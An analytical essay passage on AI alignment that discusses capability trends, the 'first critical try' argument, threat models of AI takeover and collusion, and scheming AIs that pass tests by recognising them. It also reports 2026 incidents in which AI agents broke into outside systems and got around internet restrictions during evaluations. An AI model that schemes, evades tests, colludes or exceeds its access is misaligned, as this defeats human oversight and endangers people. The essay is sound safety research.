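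### What the measurements show so far

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen as follows:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Other models came out in between, so none of these differences is a single step. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. Progress sped up and then stayed fairly steady. On this scale, a jump would be a single model that beat the previous record by a wide margin, such as 7 points, which is about half a year's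 progress.

The faster period includes o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. This is modest evidence for gradualism, since an important new method seems to have fitted the trend. Byrnes could reply that o1 was still a language model.

Progress looks much more sudden on individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

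Both impressions can be accurate. Statisticians often describe the score on a test as an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* sets how steep the curve is. With *s* at 0.4, a model whose ability is 5 points below the test's difficulty scores 12 per cent, and one that is 5 points above it scores 88 per cent. If ability rises by 15 points a year, the score climbs from 12 to 88 per cent in eight months. People tend to build new tests from tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test often start at the bottom of the curve. An index that combines many tests of different difficulty rises steadily, because scores on some tests are always starting to climb while others level out.

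The same averaging could hide an important jump. If a model went from 0 to 100 per cent on a test of whether it can deceive its testers, and that test were one of twenty that count equally, the average would rise by only 5 points.

A score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, but it scored 99.9 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The first figure is the one to compare with other models. But the weights were the same in both tests, so a developer who judges a model in one set-up may be judging a much less capable system than the one that users build around it.

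METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50 per cent *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at around four months.

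Steady gains in reliability could produce this kind of growth. In the simple model of stages, an agent that is 98 per cent reliable at each stage has an even chance of getting through about 34 stages, and one that is 99 per cent reliable, about 69. Every time the error rate halves, the horizon roughly doubles. Real tasks don't divide neatly into stages, but the example shows how the horizon can grow faster and faster while the agent improves at a steady rate.

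METR's measurements have reached their limit. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It would be hard to tell a later model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. If a jump happened in this range, the most natural test to check might not show it.

### What past smoothness cannot rule out

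A smooth record is evidence against a jump only if a jump would have made the record look different, so it counts against some theories of a jump much more than others. Someone might give a jump of any kind a 30 per cent chance and think the record so far was 95 per cent likely if there will be no jump. If she believes Byrnes, she expects language models to improve smoothly until something else overtakes them, so she might think the same record 90 per cent likely before a jump. Her estimate would then fall only to 29 per cent. If she had instead expected language models themselves to leap ahead by now, and thought a record this smooth only 50 per cent likely in that case, her estimate would fall to 18 per cent.

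The public evidence also comes mostly from models that companies chose to test or release, so it doesn't show what happened within a training run, between one saved version and the next. In the fine-tuning experiments on broad misalignment, researchers could tell that the change was continuous only by testing versions saved along the way. A company that wants to rely on small steps would need to do the same in its own runs, whatever the public curves look like.

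None of these curves measures whether an AI's goals stay the same. Two agents could get the same score by completing all 32 steps of a network exercise equally often, even if one did it because its developers asked it to and the other because it wanted control of the network.

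## Whether gradual growth still has a step that cannot be tested or undone

Suppose capability grows smoothly, developers save and examine every intermediate version, and each version behaves well. One argument against the strategy of small steps survives all of this:

1. If an agent keeps getting more capable, it will eventually be able to disempower everyone who could correct it.
2. Until then, nobody can test how it would use that power, because it doesn't have it.
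3. Good behaviour without the power is weak evidence of good behaviour with it.
4. If the agent misuses the power, nobody can go back and try again.

Every safety measure therefore gets a single trial when the first agent crosses the critical threshold, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that human science could align an AI if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that the danger comes from having to succeed without them.

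### Before and After

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide the development of AI into two periods, which they call Before and After. In the first, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test alignment only in the first period, but it has to work in the second.

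An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares this to deciding whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator. Good behaviour in a trial as mock dictator of his town would tell you little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out.

Developers might try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI developers can fool is less capable than the one they need to worry about. Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Developers could instead study the AI's internals to predict what it would think given a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on an untested theory of how its mind works. The theory would also have to hold for smarter successors, whose minds may work differently.

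To show how a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, they imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Physicists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have a great many successful predictions to support their theory and only tiny warnings against it, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, so the delivery would fail.

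A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online post about the book, gives the more ordinary example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia. Both cases involve untested conditions, but Newton's laws fail because speed affects what they describe, while the machine works because nothing inside it depends on which country it is in. So the argument needs a reason to think that the new conditions After will affect whatever made the AI behave well, and their being new isn't enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have such a reason, because the AI will have an option it never had before, and its goals determine what it does with its options.

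The book's definition of Before also combines two abilities, resisting correction and taking over the world, but an agent could acquire the first long before the second. For example, an upload whose friend keeps her backup could resist correction just by persuading the friend not to use it. Her first critical try may therefore come early, even if the worst she could do is ruin her own life.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

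In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a trial with no second chance isn't necessarily dangerous. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, since the water could contain deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The worry about AI therefore rests mainly on the claim that developers can't practise in this way.

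Carlsmith then asks what an AI would need in order to take over. He distinguishes four kinds of *decisive strategic advantage*, which means roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans:

| Kind | When it exists | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
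| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Very hard, because keeping the AIs from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a longer period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI ever gains a unilateral advantage. If they succeed, the most familiar kind of first critical try never happens. But they might succeed only by using AIs to restrain one another. For instance, stopping a superhuman hacker may take an equally capable defending AI. The more people depend on such AIs, the more likely the AIs are to be able to take over by joining forces. Carlsmith mentions some ways to reduce this dependence, such as security tools that aren't agents and technologies that favour the defender, but he expects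 the dependence to be hard to avoid in the end.

The two kinds of correlation differ in how quickly people can respond. Suppose people can contain one rogue AI at a time but not two, and ten AIs go rogue at random moments over ten years. If containing each one takes a week, there is about a 16 per cent chance that one will go rogue before another is contained. If it takes six months, this is almost certain to happen. Real attempts might also cluster, because a war could tempt many AIs at once, or one AI's attempt could encourage others to join.

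### Why there may be no single moment of crossing

A decisive advantage is a matter of degree. As Carlsmith notes, any attempt by an AI to take over has some probability of success, and that probability might rise gradually over a series of AIs. People may not know when it has become dangerously high. Even if the first dangerous AI behaves well, a more powerful one may follow, so the risks add up from one generation to the next.

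But the AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its chances rise smoothly. Imagine an AI that tries to take over whenever this is true:

*p* × value of success + (1 − *p*) × value of failure − inhibition > value of behaving well

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success if it tries to seize power, and inhibition is its reluctance to try, whatever the result. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and behaving well at 20. With no inhibition, it behaves perfectly until *p* rises above 20 per cent, then tries to seize power. An inhibition of 30 raises that threshold to 50 per cent. With an inhibition of 90, the AI never tries, even if it is certain to succeed.

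A commenter on the post about the book describes how this might look to developers. The AI's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once it believes the chance is 23 per cent. Nothing seems wrong for the first 22 days. If the developers can make the AI overestimate its chances by five points, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18 per cent. They will probably stop it and learn something, but at an 18 per cent risk of disaster.

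A patient AI might give no such warning. If it expects a 95 per cent chance of success next year, it has little reason to act now with a 20 per cent chance. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month with a version that has different goals might act on much worse odds. The failed attempts that people could learn from will therefore come disproportionately from AIs that are impatient, reckless or about to lose their position.

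### Learning from earlier failures

Christiano accepts that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often treats this as if people can't learn anything useful from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and check whether they understand an AI's internals well enough to meet a demanding standard. They can even study deception in advance by investigating how an AI might change its behaviour to look more aligned.

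Christiano thinks the hardest part may be getting institutions to act on what researchers learn. People usually solve technical problems because a product doesn't work until they do. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much people can know by then.

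Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, takes a similar view in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He says that in practice there would be many generations of Bobs, which would start as interns, become managers and perhaps run a real town, then a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects any disaster to follow a series of growing failures, after people have missed many chances to prevent it.

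Other participants doubt that the failures will stay visible. One, who worked with Barak on a study of AI deception, predicts that as models get better at recognising tests, the rate of observed misbehaviour will fall to zero and look like progress. Companies will also have commercial reasons to train away visible bad behaviour without fixing its cause. Another commenter worries that if AIs share the same goals across generations, an early one might wait for a stronger one to act, and researchers could study only those too clumsy to hide.

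Barak's argument is strongest for faults that an AI has no reason to hide, or can't yet hide well. As Gillen warned, developers who train each new version to remove such faults may lose the evidence Barak relies on. They could keep more of it by never using some of their tests in training.

### A steep slope instead of a cliff

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Jan Kulveit argues that much of the disagreement about AI safety comes from different intuitions about continuity. A very steep but continuous change can look like a sudden jump from a distance, but it still passes through intermediate stages.

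People who expect a sudden jump in capability tend to sort AIs into weak ones that are safe but can't help solve alignment, and strong ones that could help but will kill everyone if they are misaligned. People who expect gradual growth think there will be AIs that can reason quite generally but are bad at planning a takeover, or that try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers could practise on these AIs, use them to help align slightly stronger ones, and show them to anyone who doubts the danger.

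Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a model for deception as they train it. If its abilities change continuously, a single training step won't take it from being hopeless at deception to killing everyone. The developers can see the problem growing and slow down or stop.

One commenter objects that gradual growth still crosses a threshold. If yesterday's AI couldn't kill everyone and today's can, the difference matters even if today's is only infinitesimally more competent. Kulveit replies that people should aim to ensure that no single AI ever gains that ability. The commenter answers that this would require adequate defences against every route to catastrophe, including manipulation, engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. If there are seven such routes and each defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all seven are ready is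 only 48 per cent.

Kulveit himself says that continuity doesn't solve alignment. He can imagine people aligning each human-level AI almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, with no idea what is going on in the world. Gradual growth gives developers time and examples, but how much that helps depends on what they can learn from an AI that is still below the threshold.

### The sharp left turn

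Soares expects these lessons to stop working just when people need them most. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems begin to work very well in fields far beyond their training. These would include fields that let them reshape the world, as people have done and chimpanzees have not. He thinks their alignment will predictably fail to generalise along with their abilities.

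Salib's chest-opening AI shows the same thing on a tiny scale. Its skill at finding keys carried over to the new environment, but it didn't pursue the goal its trainers intended.

Abilities might plausibly carry over further than goals, because false beliefs lead to failure everywhere and wrong goals often don't. An engineer with the wrong theory of bridges will see them fall down, but an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal will achieve it. This reasoning applies even if the change is gradual, since abilities could outpace alignment over ten years as well as over a week. A slower change would give developers more time to notice the problem and retrain the AI.

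Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One argument for this is that recognising a good result is often easier than achieving it. For example, a model that has learned what people mean by cruelty can apply the idea to a technology that nobody knows how to build yet.

Byrnes reconciles the two positions partly by asking how closely people supervise the AI. If they give it feedback as it enters each new field, they can correct its goals while its abilities grow. If it spends a year developing new ideas by itself, its abilities may grow without that correction. He is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

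Christiano sees no reason to expect a drastic shift from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He compares this to breeding animals. He thinks people bred to be friendly and easy to correct would quite likely stay that way across the whole present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly people carefully managed the breeding, the approach might break down only at a level far beyond that range.

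This is a good reply to anyone who imagines developers training a weak AI once and then letting it become more intelligent on its own. But it assumes that the breeders can tell who is really friendly. It also addresses only the AI's growing intelligence. Even if developers keep training the AI all the way to the threshold, they may still be unable to train it on a real opportunity to take over.

### Making the crossing smaller

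Carlsmith replies to the book in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He agrees that AIs built with current methods may have strange, inhuman motives, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely too heavily on the idea that an AI's goals must be exactly right.

An AI's values would have to be nearly perfect if people wanted it to reshape the whole future in pursuit of them. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, and he thinks such AIs can have more flaws. He compares them to a program that sorts photographs of cats, and the future-shaping kind to a program that tries to create the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat usually does little harm in sorting photographs, but it matters much more when the program searches for an extreme.

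His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which is almost the same as honesty but differs in some unusual cases. If honesty would have stopped the AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do so too, because it only needs to agree with honesty in the dangerous situations that actually arise.

Carlsmith also thinks developers might be able to cross the threshold without making the AI smarter at that moment. They would raise its capability only while it had no dangerous options, then train and test it extensively at the new level. They would give it more access to the world only after that, so the AI that first had dangerous options would be the same one they had tested.

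This refinement helps the strategy of small steps because it divides one dangerous change into a change of mind and a change of circumstances, and developers can make the second gradually. They might let the AI run one small laboratory before they let it run ten. But the method depends on keeping a very capable AI confined during the tests. Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerous once it can manipulate people like machinery and has any two-way contact with them, which would include its testers. The plan therefore looks more promising for AIs of intermediate ability, the kind Carlsmith mainly has in mind.

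Carlsmith is also far from confident. He is very worried about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in order to gain power later. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to reject power, and wants to use earlier AIs to find a better method. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, but spoke only for himself.

### What could carry evidence across the threshold

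Tests on an AI below the threshold would better predict its behaviour above the threshold if the same mechanism produced its good behaviour in both cases. Researchers could look for the internal activity that makes an AI turn down small opportunities for power, and check whether the same activity appears when the AI considers large ones.

That mechanism might not survive further learning. Carlsmith points out that an AI's concept of lying could stop fitting the world once the AI starts to think in very different terms, much as physicists' concepts changed with quantum mechanics. The mechanism could also survive but be too weak. In the formula for attempts, an AI with an inhibition of 30 and one with an inhibition of 90 both refuse a 40 per cent chance of success, so no number of tests at 40 per cent could distinguish them. At 60 per cent, only the first makes its attempt.

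The evidence also depends on whether an AI behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Suppose 30 per cent of the AIs that a training method produces are schemers. Each AI takes 1,000 tests that offer it a fake opportunity to seize power. Honest AIs always pass, and schemers fail only when they mistake a test for the real thing:

| How often a schemer mistakes a test for reality | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Chance that an AI which passed is a schemer |
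|---|---|---|
| 1 test in 100 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 90% | 28% |
| Never | 100% | 30% |

If scheming AIs always recognise a test, even a thousand passes won't help developers tell whether an AI is scheming. A few convincing tests would therefore be more useful than many unconvincing ones. But convincing tests will probably become harder to build as AIs become more capable.

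A third possibility is to have several independent AIs check one another. An AI that wanted to take over would then have to defeat the others or persuade them to join it, so its goals would matter less. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this arrangement would also get only one real trial. People could rehearse it with weaker AIs, but that wouldn't show what strong AIs would do together once they could take over.

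The AIs might also fail together. If they come from the same company, they may share a flaw. If they come from different companies, they may still see that a deal would benefit them all. Developers could restrict and monitor the AIs' communication channels, and Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman. He expects such control to be difficult with much more capable AIs, especially where people can't follow what they are doing.

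These safeguards could still reinforce one another. Independent AIs would make an attempt less likely to succeed, and a moderate inhibition might then be enough to prevent one. In the formula, an inhibition of 30 does not prevent an attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success, but it does if other AIs reduce that chance to 40 per cent.

### Stopping below the threshold

An agent that can't test the crossing could decide not to cross. This may suit an upload who is already clever enough for everything she wants to do. Developers could also stop at AIs that are useful but not yet able to take over. Christiano expects such AIs to speed up alignment research and provide convincing demonstrations of the danger.

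Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that a misaligned AI might pretend to level off at about human ability while it kept improving. Developers would need to stop well below their best estimate of the threshold, and the less they trusted their measurements, the more useful capability they would have to give up.

The threshold can also move. Putting an AI in charge of more power stations, laboratories and weapons would lower it, so the AI could cross it even if its weights never changed again. Better defences would raise it. Developers who want to stay below the threshold must therefore limit what the AI controls as well as how intelligent it is.

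They also need other developers to stop. Christiano describes "don't build powerful AI systems" as a difficult policy problem, requiring a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much weaker.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested whether companies would stop after a failure. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during evaluations. Both paused some of their training and later resumed it.

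OpenAI paused some training again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. By 7 October, there was no public sign that this pause had ended.

These events support Barak's expectation that serious failures will come before a fatal one. The agents did damage outside their tests, and people found out, stopped them and changed procedures. But this happened while the companies could still switch the agents off.

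A company's willingness to pause also depends on its competitors. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and on governments to cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that he also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.
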